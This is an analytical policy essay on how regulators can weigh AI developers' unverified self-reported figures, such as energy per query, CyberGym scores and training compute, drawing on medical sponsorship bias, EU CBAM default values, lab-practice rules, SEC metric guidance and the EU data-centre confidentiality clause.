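Experimental evidence suggests that people aren't suspicious enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting when nothing was revealed, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting tended to withhold more, and on average their expectations were accurate.

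A laboratory game is very different from a ministry, where staff have more time and experience. But the finding about feedback is worrying for governance bodies, because a regulator rarely learns the figure a company has withheld and so has few chances to correct how it interprets silence. In the grades example, an employer who treated silent students as average would give everyone below 3.0 a reason to stay silent.

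### How a bias can be measured

Medical researchers have measured the bias of interested parties by comparing studies with different funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drug and device studies, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 other studies reported favourable efficacy results, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

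The usual signs of poor research didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment). They did worse on a less common check, whether a study's conclusions agree with its own results. A company can therefore meet every item on a good checklist of methods and still produce a biased body of evidence.

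*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that, across all the psychiatric drugs it studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. The study compared trials that tested the same combination of drugs under different funders, so that the result wouldn't just reflect companies sponsoring trials of better drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, which made Effexor, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

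Most of this effect arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, and it was smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Differences in doses, patients and trial length explained little of it.

Publishing the method may not be enough to remove such a bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Among all these trials, the share was 90% where the full protocol was available and 84% where it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The high percentages don't by themselves prove bias, because these were some of the most cited trials of their time and successful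 drugs attract citations. Even when disclosure doesn't prevent a company's bias, it still lets readers detect and correct for it.

Officials can borrow the medical method by comparing developers' figures with independent ones for the same quantity, but they should not apply the medical numbers directly to AI. The 1.27 describes how often results are favourable, so dividing a benchmark score by it, or multiplying a watt-hour figure by it, would make no sense.

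Epoch AI's comparison of seven scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, is a small example. The developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and the gaps had a standard deviation of about 1 point. An official could use these figures as the expected bias and its uncertainty for the next developer's score on that test. But seven cases provide little information about rare large errors. The 10-point gap for an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be almost impossible under those assumptions, so the official should allow for more uncertainty than the seven gaps suggest. There is no such set of comparisons for energy per query, so the official has to use judgement to estimate the bias.

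### Whether developers have much reason to mislead

Some researchers would expect little deliberate bias from AI developers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in reports on the models they use inside the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risks of such use. Developers' statements form a written record that regulators and others can cite if a claim later proves false or incomplete.

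This is a good reason not to expect companies to invent figures. A false figure in an official document could harm a company far more than an unimpressive one, and staff who know the truth may leave or disclose it. But a written record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the error. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate risks if no outsider can check its report.

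The argument is also much weaker for the kinds of bias that seem most common. Altman's 0.34 Wh could be accurate whether or not it counts idle machines, and a company that publishes only the best of ten scores has written nothing false. Drug companies also leave extensive written records, under stricter rules than AI developers face, yet Oostrom still found a large sponsorship effect, which came mainly from unpublished results. An official who accepts the argument should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of an outright lie, but keep most of the allowance for narrow measurement boundaries and selective reporting.

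Pressure to disclose may even discourage a company from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues mention this risk for internal governance, where a developer might avoid examining its own practices closely so that it doesn't have to publish bad findings. In terms of Dye's model, the company would be choosing to have nothing to disclose, so its later statement that it has no data would be true but misleading.

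### Figures that hurt the company

A figure that makes its own publisher look bad usually deserves more weight, since the company had a reason to understate it or leave it out. But this only supports the claim that the truth is about that bad or worse. If a company reports 2 Wh per query when outsiders expected 0.8, the true figure is unlikely to be far below 2 but could well be higher, so the official should treat 2 as a probable minimum.

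Companies also have reasons other than candour to publish bad news. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than the simple models predict. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent. If a company gains that reputation, people might accept its next, more flattering figure too easily. OpenAI published its unflattering estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning in a post that advertised a large improvement in the model's responses, and the estimate doesn't make that improvement more credible.

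It is often hard to tell which way a company's interest runs, because different audiences want different things:

| Figure | Reasons to want it high | Reasons to want it low |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Impresses investors and customers | Keeps the model below the EU's threshold |
| Score on a hacking test | Helps to sell security products | Avoids costly safeguards or a delayed release |
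| AI's contribution to the company's own research | Suggests rapid progress to investors | Avoids alarming regulators and spurring rivals |
| Incidents detected | Suggests careful monitoring | Suggests a safe product |

Charnock and colleagues describe several of these conflicts. If a developer revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. If it revealed that its models work for long periods without human review, regulators might examine it more closely. Smith adds that publishing even good news can hurt a developer, since evidence of strong demand may attract competitors.

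A single statement can both hurt and help the company that makes it. Amazon retracted nearly all its reports of possible child abuse images in training data. Admitting to so many false alarms was embarrassing, but the retraction also meant that the data contained far fewer confirmed abuse images than the original reports had suggested, which was good news for the company. An official therefore can't treat the retraction purely as a statement against interest.

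The date and audience of a figure often help in deciding how much weight to give it. A compute figure from a presentation to investors is more likely to be too high, and one from a letter arguing that a model falls outside the EU's strictest rules is more likely to be too low. If a company has given the same number to both audiences, neither a motive to overstate nor one to understate explains it well, and it deserves more trust than if the company had given it to only one.

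When the direction of the bias remains unclear, the official should assume no bias on average but allow for more uncertainty. Suppose Altman's 0.34 Wh seemed as likely to be overstated as understated by a factor of 1.5. Total uncertainty would rise from 0.5 to about 0.64, and the weight on the report would fall from 66% to 54%. The final estimate would be 0.50 Wh instead of 0.59. Whether that difference matters depends on the authority's decision.

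## Acting on an unverified figure and recording it

An authority often has to decide before anyone has verified a company's figure. It can accept the figure but label it unverified, use it only as an upper or lower bound, replace it with a default value, draw an adverse inference (assume that evidence the company withheld would have hurt its case), or postpone the decision. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake in each direction would do, and on who could easily supply better evidence.

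Suppose a planner is sizing the power supply for a chatbot service and has only OpenAI's 0.34 Wh per query to go on. In the earlier worked example, the median estimate was 0.59 Wh when the method was hidden. Building for exactly that amount would be risky if a shortage costs more than spare capacity. The planner can choose a percentile of the estimate instead:

percentile = cost of a shortage / (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

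If each unit of missing capacity costs four times as much as each unit of surplus, the planner should use the 80th percentile, which is 0.84 Wh in that example. If OpenAI disclosed a sound method, the 80th percentile would be only 0.38 Wh, so the same caution would require less than half the capacity.

Similar reasoning applies to yes-or-no decisions. If leaving out necessary safeguards would be nine times as bad as imposing needless ones, an authority should require them whenever the chance that they are needed is above 10%.

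### Labels, bounds, delays and adverse inferences

Labeling a figure as unverified is enough when no plausible error in it would change the decision. The label should name the company in the same sentence as the number, because people often copy a sentence without its footnote.

A bound is useful when the likely direction of the error is clear. In the system card (a long technical report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats outside testers' results on simulated cyberattacks as a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. A lower bound can justify a restriction if it exceeds a regulator's danger threshold, since a higher true score wouldn't change the decision. But it can't justify an exemption, because the true score could be above the threshold even when the reported score is below it.

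Postponing makes sense if better evidence will arrive soon and waiting does little harm. Suppose a wrong decision would cost €10 million, the chance of one is 30% today, and a month of meter readings would cut that to 5%. Waiting would save €2.5 million on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. It also matters who the delay hurts. A company waiting for a building permit will want a quick decision, but one whose model is already on sale may be happy to wait for years. In the second case, the authority should make a provisional decision and set a date for revisiting it.

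An adverse inference is suitable only when the company has the evidence, or could easily get it, and won't hand it over. In US anti-dumping cases, for example, the Commerce Department can fill gaps in the evidence with facts unfavourable to a foreign exporter that doesn't cooperate to the best of its ability. US federal courts are stricter about lost electronic records. They let a jury presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

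Before drawing such an inference, a regulator should check that it has the legal power to do so, ask for the specific item in writing, and explain what it will assume if the company refuses. Training compute usually meets the conditions, but energy use on rented machines often doesn't. The inference should also stay within the evidence. If outside estimates for a model run from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator could assume the top of that range but would have no basis for assuming 10²⁷.

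### Default values in EU climate law

Since January 2026 the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) has charged importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser for the emissions from making them. Importers can declare a plant's actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must check, or use a default value. Defaults used to be a fallback, but *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*, a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that importers can now choose freely between the two for everything except electricity.

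The default is the average emission intensity of the exporting country, plus a mark-up. If reliable data are missing, the Commission uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest intensities. For most goods the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports these rates from the draft regulation, and OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* gives the same timetable. Fertilisers have a mark-up of 1%, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Brussels suspends tariffs on some fertilisers to offset CBAM costs* (2026).

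The European Commission lists a July 2026 correction to the regulation that replaced the columns of marked-up values with a calculation method. The correction's opening paragraphs, reprinted in *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026) on Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law, mention no change in the rates, so the 10% rate probably still applied in December 2026. The Commission must revise the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027.

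The Commission's reasons for the mark-up appear in the original regulation, which Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025) reprints. Some plants emit more than their country's average, and without a mark-up, importers of their goods would pay too little. Suppose a country's steel plants emit between 1 and 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, spread evenly. The average is 2 tonnes, so the default with a 10% mark-up is 2.2. Importers from cleaner plants will pay for verification if the saving is large enough, while those from plants above 2.2 will take the default. These dirtier plants average 2.6 tonnes, so the default understates their emissions by 15%. With a 30% mark-up, it would still understate the emissions of the plants that use it by 7%.

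A default equal to the average is therefore too low whenever companies can choose whether to use it. The Commission also prevents importers from gaining by claiming not to know where a material in their goods was produced. If an importer can't identify the country, it must use the default of the country with the highest emission intensity for that material.

Authorities can make mistakes too. The defaults fill more than 2,400 pages, and the July correction fixed a series of copying errors. For instance, values for Albania, Zambia and several other countries were missing, so importers faced a general default that was at least as high. The corrections apply retroactively. An authority that sets its own defaults needs a similar way to correct them, and should record which version it used for each decision.

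Plants in the EU's emissions trading system must file a verified report every year and can't opt for a default instead. If a plant misses the deadline, Article 70 of the EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation requires the national authority to make a conservative estimate, meaning one designed not to understate emissions, so the plant has little to gain by not reporting.

### Whether AI has credible defaults

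A default for steel is credible because many plants make similar products by a few known processes, and the technology changes slowly. Few AI figures meet these conditions:

| Missing figure | Possible default | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of chips during training | 50% of top speed | Too low for an unusually efficient run |
| Peak power of a data centre | Full rated power of its equipment | Usually too high |
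| Energy per query | None | Varies over a thousandfold by task and soon goes out of date |
| Score on a dangerous-ability test | Treat the model like the most capable one tested | Burdens harmless models |
| Number of incidents | None | Depends on the product, its users and how hard the company looks |

Compute is the most promising candidate for a default value. Suppose a developer confirms that it used 5,000 of the H800 chips described earlier for 60 days but won't disclose their utilisation. At top speed, the chips would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A default utilisation of 50% gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At the 35% implied by DeepSeek's figures, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. A developer with 35% utilisation could easily avoid the default by showing its training logs. As with steel, the default needs to be higher than the typical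 value, or only developers with inefficient runs would come forward with evidence.

For dangerous abilities, a made-up test score would be meaningless, so the authority would by default presume that a model is dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. This would be unfair to small companies if it applied to everyone, so it makes more sense above a compute threshold. For energy per query, the authority can ask for the service's total electricity use instead.

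### How two scientific reports label company evidence

A scientific panel mostly describes evidence, so labelling an unverified figure is usually its best option. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned about information asymmetry, but it labelled companies' figures inconsistently in its July 2026 report. The panel names OpenAI as the source of ChatGPT's user numbers. It also writes that AI developers "reportedly" use AI to generate 75% of their new code, yet cites only a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so a reader would mistake one company's statement for an industry-wide figure.

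The panel does not label its figures for CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws. It reports 83.1% for "2026 frontier preview models", 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier, with no reference for any of the three. But the text box containing them opens with Anthropic's Mythos model, so a careful reader could guess where the first two came from.

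That guess would almost certainly be right. Anthropic reported scores of 0.83 for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, which match the panel's numbers after rounding. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which the panel cites elsewhere in the same box, also compares these two models on CyberGym. The panel's "models" therefore seem to be a single model, tested by the company that made it. The 22.6% is harder to trace. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the test, reported about 20% for the best systems of the time.

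A proper label can be short. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), a trade publication's chart of the Mythos scores, includes a note that Anthropic ran the tests on its own harness.

The key findings of the other major assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), attribute the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies". But they also put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, without naming who counted them. OpenAI had given the same number for ChatGPT alone in August 2025, so this may well be a company figure too. The first edition, from January 2025, put an asterisk beside references that came from AI companies, which any panel could easily copy.

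Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, although its writers had full discretion over the content. Such a review lets companies press for more favourable wording, but it also gives the writers an easy way to ask who ran a test, on which version, and with what settings.

### What the IPCC and GRADE would do with 83.1%

The UN panel lists topics on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, but it doesn't grade its confidence in individual findings. Climate science and medicine both have scales for this.

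The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high. Under its 2010 guidance, authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both. A separate scale expresses probability: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors generally use it only for findings in which they have high confidence.

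Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, which has four levels of certainty, from very low to high. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias, or indirectness (the studies answer a somewhat different question). They can also raise it, for example if the effect is very large.

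An IPCC author would probably have low confidence in the exact 83.1%, since the only evidence for it is one test by a company with an interest in the result. But the author could have medium or high confidence that leading models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, because AISI's separate tests also support that conclusion.

A GRADE reviewer would find the score precise, because with 1,507 tasks its margin of error is only about 1.9 points. The reviewer would still lower the rating for risk of bias, because the developer ran the test and disclosed only part of the setup. If the question was whether the model could break into a well-defended company, the reviewer would lower the rating again for indirectness. Those two reductions would take it from high to low certainty. GRADE was designed for medical treatments, so starting an AI test at high is a judgement.

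The reasons behind a GRADE rating may be more useful to a regulator than the rating itself, because each one suggests what to ask for next. Full transcripts would reduce the concern about bias, and a test against a defended network would reduce the indirectness. A low grade means the true ability could be well above or below the reported one, not that the danger is small, so it is a good reason to test further but not to drop safeguards.

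### If a panel left out every opaque figure

Strict standards could leave a panel with nothing to report on the newest systems, because outsiders often can't test them. Anthropic, for example, gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. This is a convincing argument against excluding opaque figures altogether. A panel that accepted only the score in the original CyberGym paper would have printed about 20% in July 2026. Taking 15 points off Anthropic's score to allow for bias would still leave 68%. Excluding Anthropic's score would therefore have misled readers far more than printing it.

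The panel could have printed the score with a label and a low grade, then looked for evidence that others can check, some of which is in its own report. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The maintainers have since patched it, so outside experts can examine both the flaw and the fix. For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published a hash of the details, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had them in April.

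The panel also cites Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This count comes from Mozilla, not the AI developer. It isn't a clean measure of the model's ability, since Mozilla may also have put more effort into looking for bugs. The panel calls the change a 1,000% surge, but the increase was at least 1,310%, measured from 30 a month.

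### A record for one figure

An official who uses an unverified figure should keep a short record of its limits, so that a colleague can reuse it without repeating the research. This is what the record for the CyberGym figure might look like in December 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "2026 frontier preview models achieved an 83.1% success rate" (UN panel, July 2026) |
| Wording to use | Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview reproduced about 83% of 1,507 known software flaws in its own tests. |
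| Provenance | Almost certainly Anthropic, April 2026; repeated by the UN panel without attribution |
| Quantity | Share of tasks solved, with one attempt at each |
| Boundary | Reproducing a known flaw from a description and the code; excludes finding new flaws, fixing them and attacking defended networks |
| Missing information | Prompt, scaffold and token budget; whether the training data included the flaws or their fixes; unpublished results from other versions |
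| Independent range | None for this model; about 20% for the best systems of mid-2025 |
| Weight | High for a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6; moderate for a score near 80%; none for the decimal |
| Permitted use | Evidence that the model can reproduce most flaws of this kind; not for ranking companies, predicting real attacks or exempting the model from safeguards |
| Review | 1 March 2027, or when an outsider publishes a score for this model |

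The improvement gets high weight because the two Anthropic models' scores differ by 16 points, with a margin of error of only about 3 on that difference. Different setups could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The boundary is narrow, which is why *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test with 920 flaws, in which an agent must find the flaw, prove that it exists and write a fix. A score on that test would need its own record.

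The review date matters because models and scores change. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals. The company had also revised some earlier scores on Cybench, another hacking test, after finding that its grader had marked successful answers as wrong.

Anthropic could fill some of the gaps with little effort, and without publishing its scaffold, by giving its results and transcripts to the CyberGym team to check. If the team confirmed the 83.1% figure, the official could raise the weight given to a score near 80% from moderate to high.

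## Writing rules that make developers disclose their methods

A disclosure rule requires every company to explain how it measured its figures, and it can make the answers public. Without one, officials have to ask each company separately, and each new official has to ask again. Other fields have such rules, often written after a scandal showed that regulators had relied on numbers nobody could check.

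### Records an inspector can follow

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories once ran more than a third of the toxicology tests in the United States. Chemical and drug companies paid it to test whether their products harmed animals, and regulators approved products partly on its reports. In 1976 a Food and Drug Administration inspector became suspicious of one of its drug studies and visited the laboratory. Investigators found that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. Federal auditors later rejected more than two-thirds of the studies they examined, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud.

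The FDA responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice (GLP), and the OECD adopted an international version in 1981. A GLP laboratory must write a plan before the study starts and name one scientist who is responsible for the whole study. Staff record every departure from the plan. A quality assurance unit that takes no part in the study inspects it, and the laboratory keeps the raw data so that a government inspector can reconstruct the result.

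Countries in the OECD system accept each other's GLP studies, which saves companies from repeating them. The rules haven't ended fraud, and nobody can say how much they have prevented, because undetected fraud can't be counted. In 2019 former employees of LPT, a German laboratory with GLP certification, accused it of manipulating study data. GLP also doesn't ensure that a test is well designed, since a laboratory can follow a poor plan perfectly. In the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, academic scientists complained that regulators preferred GLP studies to more sensitive university research.

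Similar duties would suit AI evaluations that support a safety claim. Under GLP-style rules, Anthropic would have had to record that an answer was missing from its February 2026 staff survey. But they would still have allowed the survey's lowest option to cover every probability below 50%.

### Naming studies before the results are in

GLP governs how a laboratory runs a study, but a company can still run five compliant studies and submit only the two with the most favorable results. EU Regulation 2019/1381, on food safety, is meant to prevent this. It followed a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, in which more than a million people signed a petition to, among other things, stop regulators from relying on companies' unpublished studies.

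Since March 2021, a company that commissions a study to support an application must tell the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) the study's title, scope, laboratory and dates before work begins. The laboratory must notify EFSA too. If the company submits a study that EFSA wasn't notified of, or leaves out one that it was, and can't justify this, the application is invalid. Once the company corrects the problem, EFSA waits another six months before starting its assessment. EFSA also publishes the studies. A company can ask it to keep certain items secret, such as details of a manufacturing process, but must show that publication would significantly harm its interests.

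The effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many unfavourable studies companies left out before 2021. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where Oostrom found that the apparent advantage of a sponsor's own drug was smaller after journals began to require trials to be registered in advance.

The rule would be harder to apply to AI. A feeding study on rats can last two years, and an outside laboratory often runs it, so EFSA can compare the laboratory's notification with the company's. An AI developer can run a benchmark on its own machines in an afternoon and see the score before notifying the regulator that it plans to run the test. Advance notice would work best for tests run by an outside evaluator, or for tests whose questions the regulator releases only after the developer has registered a model version. It should probably also be limited to tests that support a safety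 claim or a release decision, since developers run far too many others to give notice of each one.

### Definitions for investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States publish many numbers that accounting standards don't define, such as active users. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on these metrics. Under the guidance, a company should define the metric, explain how it calculates it, and say why it is useful to investors. If the company makes a material change to the method, it should explain what changed and why, and it may need to recalculate earlier figures.

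The SEC's guidance leaves the choice of method to the company and doesn't require an outside audit of the metric. It interprets existing law, so a company that ignores it risks legal trouble mainly if the result misleads investors. In April 2022 Twitter told investors that it had overstated its daily users by up to 1.9 million for three years because it had counted linked accounts separately. It also published corrected figures. The guidance doesn't fully explain this disclosure, since Twitter had made a similar correction in 2017. But the example shows what the SEC's approach can achieve, because readers could see the mistake, its cause and its size, which was about 1% of users.

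Alphabet and Meta are already subject to this guidance because their shares trade in the US. An AI developer that followed the same standard when reporting weekly users would have to explain whether it counts people or accounts and what someone has to do to be "active". A legislator could apply almost the same wording to energy and incident figures.

The EU has gone further with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Investors had found that agencies often scored the same company very differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54. More than half of the divergence arose because agencies measured the same thing differently, and most of the rest because they measured different things. Differences in weighting mattered little.

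A new EU regulation on these ratings has applied since 2 July 2026. Rating agencies need authorisation, must publish their methods and main assumptions, and must manage conflicts of interest. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them but may not interfere with their methods. The regulation has applied for only five months, which is too short to judge its effect. Disclosure alone may not bring the ratings closer together, because two agencies can explain their methods fully and still disagree. Likewise, it might not bring Google's and Mistral's water figures closer together.

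### A transparency rule that would have discounted sound studies

A rule that demands openness can also lead an agency to discount good evidence. On 6 January 2021, two weeks before a change of president, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule on the science behind its major regulations. The agency would generally give less weight to a key study of how a pollutant's dose affects health if outsiders couldn't obtain the data needed to check it. The head of the agency could grant exceptions.

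The best-known study at risk was the 1993 Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults in the United States. It found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The researchers couldn't publish the medical records because they had promised participants confidentiality. Yet the study had passed a stronger test than most studies with public data. The Health Effects Institute, a research body funded by the EPA and the motor industry, arranged for independent analysts to examine the data in confidence, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the results.

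A federal court in Montana vacated the rule on 1 February 2021, less than four weeks after publication. The EPA, under new leadership, had asked the court to do so. The court acted on grounds of procedure and legal authority, so it never decided whether the policy was wise.

The EPA's defenders were right that a regulation that costs billions should rest on results others can check. But the rule treated publication as the main way to check them, and it did not distinguish between hiding a method for one's own benefit and protecting a patient. An AI rule with the same fault would discount a government institute's classified weapons tests, or a clinician's review of private conversations with a chatbot. A better rule would restore a study's full weight once a qualified outsider has reanalysed the data in confidence and can publish any disagreement.

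### An energy figure without a method

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must include in their technical documentation, such as the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing it used. The Act sets no method for measuring or estimating it. Developers give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, so the public doesn't see it.

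DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the missing method matters. The earlier estimate of about 3,700 megawatt-hours for its pre-training included the chips, the rest of the server and the cooling. Counting only the chips, at their rated power of 0.7 kilowatts each, gives about 1,900 megawatt-hours. Either figure would count as an estimate under Annex XI.

The voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to describe how they measured or estimated training energy. It lets them omit the figure if they lack critical information from a hardware or computing supplier, provided they explain what is missing. A complaint to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 challenged this exemption.

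There is a case for the exemption, because a developer that rents machines may have no access to a meter. But the exemption also gives the developer little reason to ask for meter readings when it signs the contract. The Code could keep the exemption and still require the developer to show that it asked for readings, name the supplier and report the chip-hours it used. The AI Office could then make its own estimate from the chip-hours. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend changes but can't strike out part of the Code, so even a successful complaint would need the Commission's cooperation.

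The Commission can address this more directly, because Article 53 of the Act lets it set measurement methods through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. A consultation on such a method closed in May 2026, but consultations aren't binding. Before comparing two Annex XI figures, an official should therefore check whether the Commission has since adopted a method and whether both figures follow it.

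### The secrecy clause in the EU's data-centre scheme

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centres, the buildings where AI runs, to publish their energy use, water use and other indicators if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Trade secrets and other confidential information are exempt. A delegated regulation of March 2024 set up a European database and specified what operators must file in it.

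Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced how the regulation changed between its first draft and its final text. The December 2023 draft provided for publication in aggregated form. In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article, and the final regulation included it almost word for word. The article requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres".

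AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, written with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes the lobby group DigitalEurope's worry about "access requests from competitors and NGOs". Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency and is taking steps towards it while protecting confidential business information.

"We reject the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying," Commission spokeswoman Anna-Kaisa Itkonen said, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). An unnamed EU official told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal and that the final text reflected many comments. The official is partly right, because the first draft already planned to publish only totals and averages. But that plan didn't prevent a journalist from requesting the figures for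 one site, and the new article was meant to prevent such requests. The similarity of the wording is also hard to explain by coincidence.

People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner another reason for the clause. If each site's figures became public, operators might stop reporting despite the legal duty. That is a real risk when a regulator has weak powers, and a confidential figure may be more useful to it than none. The obvious alternative is to penalise operators who don't report. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that promotes a fossil-free internet, said in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for operators who had failed to report.

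Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may break EU transparency law and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called it a clear violation. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to its "sweeping presumption of confidentiality" and argued that authorities should decide case by case. AlgorithmWatch adds that a delegated act isn't supposed to contradict its parent law, in this case a directive that makes publication the norm.

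The objection to a blanket rule seems the strongest. Under the Convention, authorities may protect commercial information but should weigh the public interest in disclosure. Information on emissions has special protection against being withheld. That helps less here, because electricity use isn't an emission from the site and the database's list of indicators has no figure for carbon dioxide. An authority that considered each request individually might therefore still keep some figures secret.

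In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to delete it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, requested the indicators under freedom-of-information laws in all 27 member states. It then took the matter to the Convention's Compliance Committee (Lighthouse Reports, 2026, *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*). *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the committee was due to rule on admissibility in November 2026. That ruling decides only whether the committee will hear the case, so it is not a finding for or against the clause.

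### How complete the database is

Like most press reports on the scheme, Schmidt and Joyner say that only 36% of eligible data centres, around 770, had reported, and that the Commission considered 80% of the data accurate and reliable. The official source, the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), is a consultants' report issued by the Publications Office of the EU. It gives slightly lower figures, 35% and 76.8%, both of which need explaining.

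The 35% is 770 reporting sites divided by an estimated 2,199 in the EU. The consultants built the estimate largely from an online directory in which operators list themselves, and they couldn't tell how many of the 2,199 were large enough to have to report. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. The compliance rate was therefore 28% if all 2,199 had to report, or 41% if a third of them were too small.

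Germany accounts for 335 of the 770 sites. Its national law starts at 300 kilowatts, so some of its sites wouldn't have to report elsewhere. In the rest of the EU, 25% of the estimated sites reported. Six countries had no usable data. Another five had fewer than three reporting sites, so the Commission, which publishes only aggregates, withheld their national averages to avoid exposing individual operators.

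The consultants attribute many of the gaps to causes other than bad faith. The scheme was new, bulk uploads failed, and several governments were late. A company that rents out space in its data centre may not have data on its customers' servers. For the first year, operators could also omit key figures such as total energy and water if they gave a reason.

In the 76.8% figure, "reliable" means plausible. The consultants checked whether values fell within expected ranges, such as 50 to 8,760 hours of full-power operation a year. A site with 2 megawatts of equipment that uses 10 million kilowatt-hours a year runs for the equivalent of 5,000 hours at full power. If it reported only half that energy, the result would be 2,500 hours, which would still pass the check.

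Even the 76.8% figure for data quality is hard to reproduce, because the method behind it is unclear. The consultants list 183 sites as potentially unreliable on full-load hours alone, but only 151 overall, so a site didn't have to pass every check to count as reliable. Dividing 151 by 770 gives about 20%, which may be where "80% reliable" came from.

Some averages are plainly wrong. The mean installed power is 17,075 kilowatts, compared with a median of 1,287, although only 55 sites reported more than 10,000. A few operators probably entered watts as kilowatts. An automatic warning for impossible values would catch many such errors, and the consultants were preparing one.

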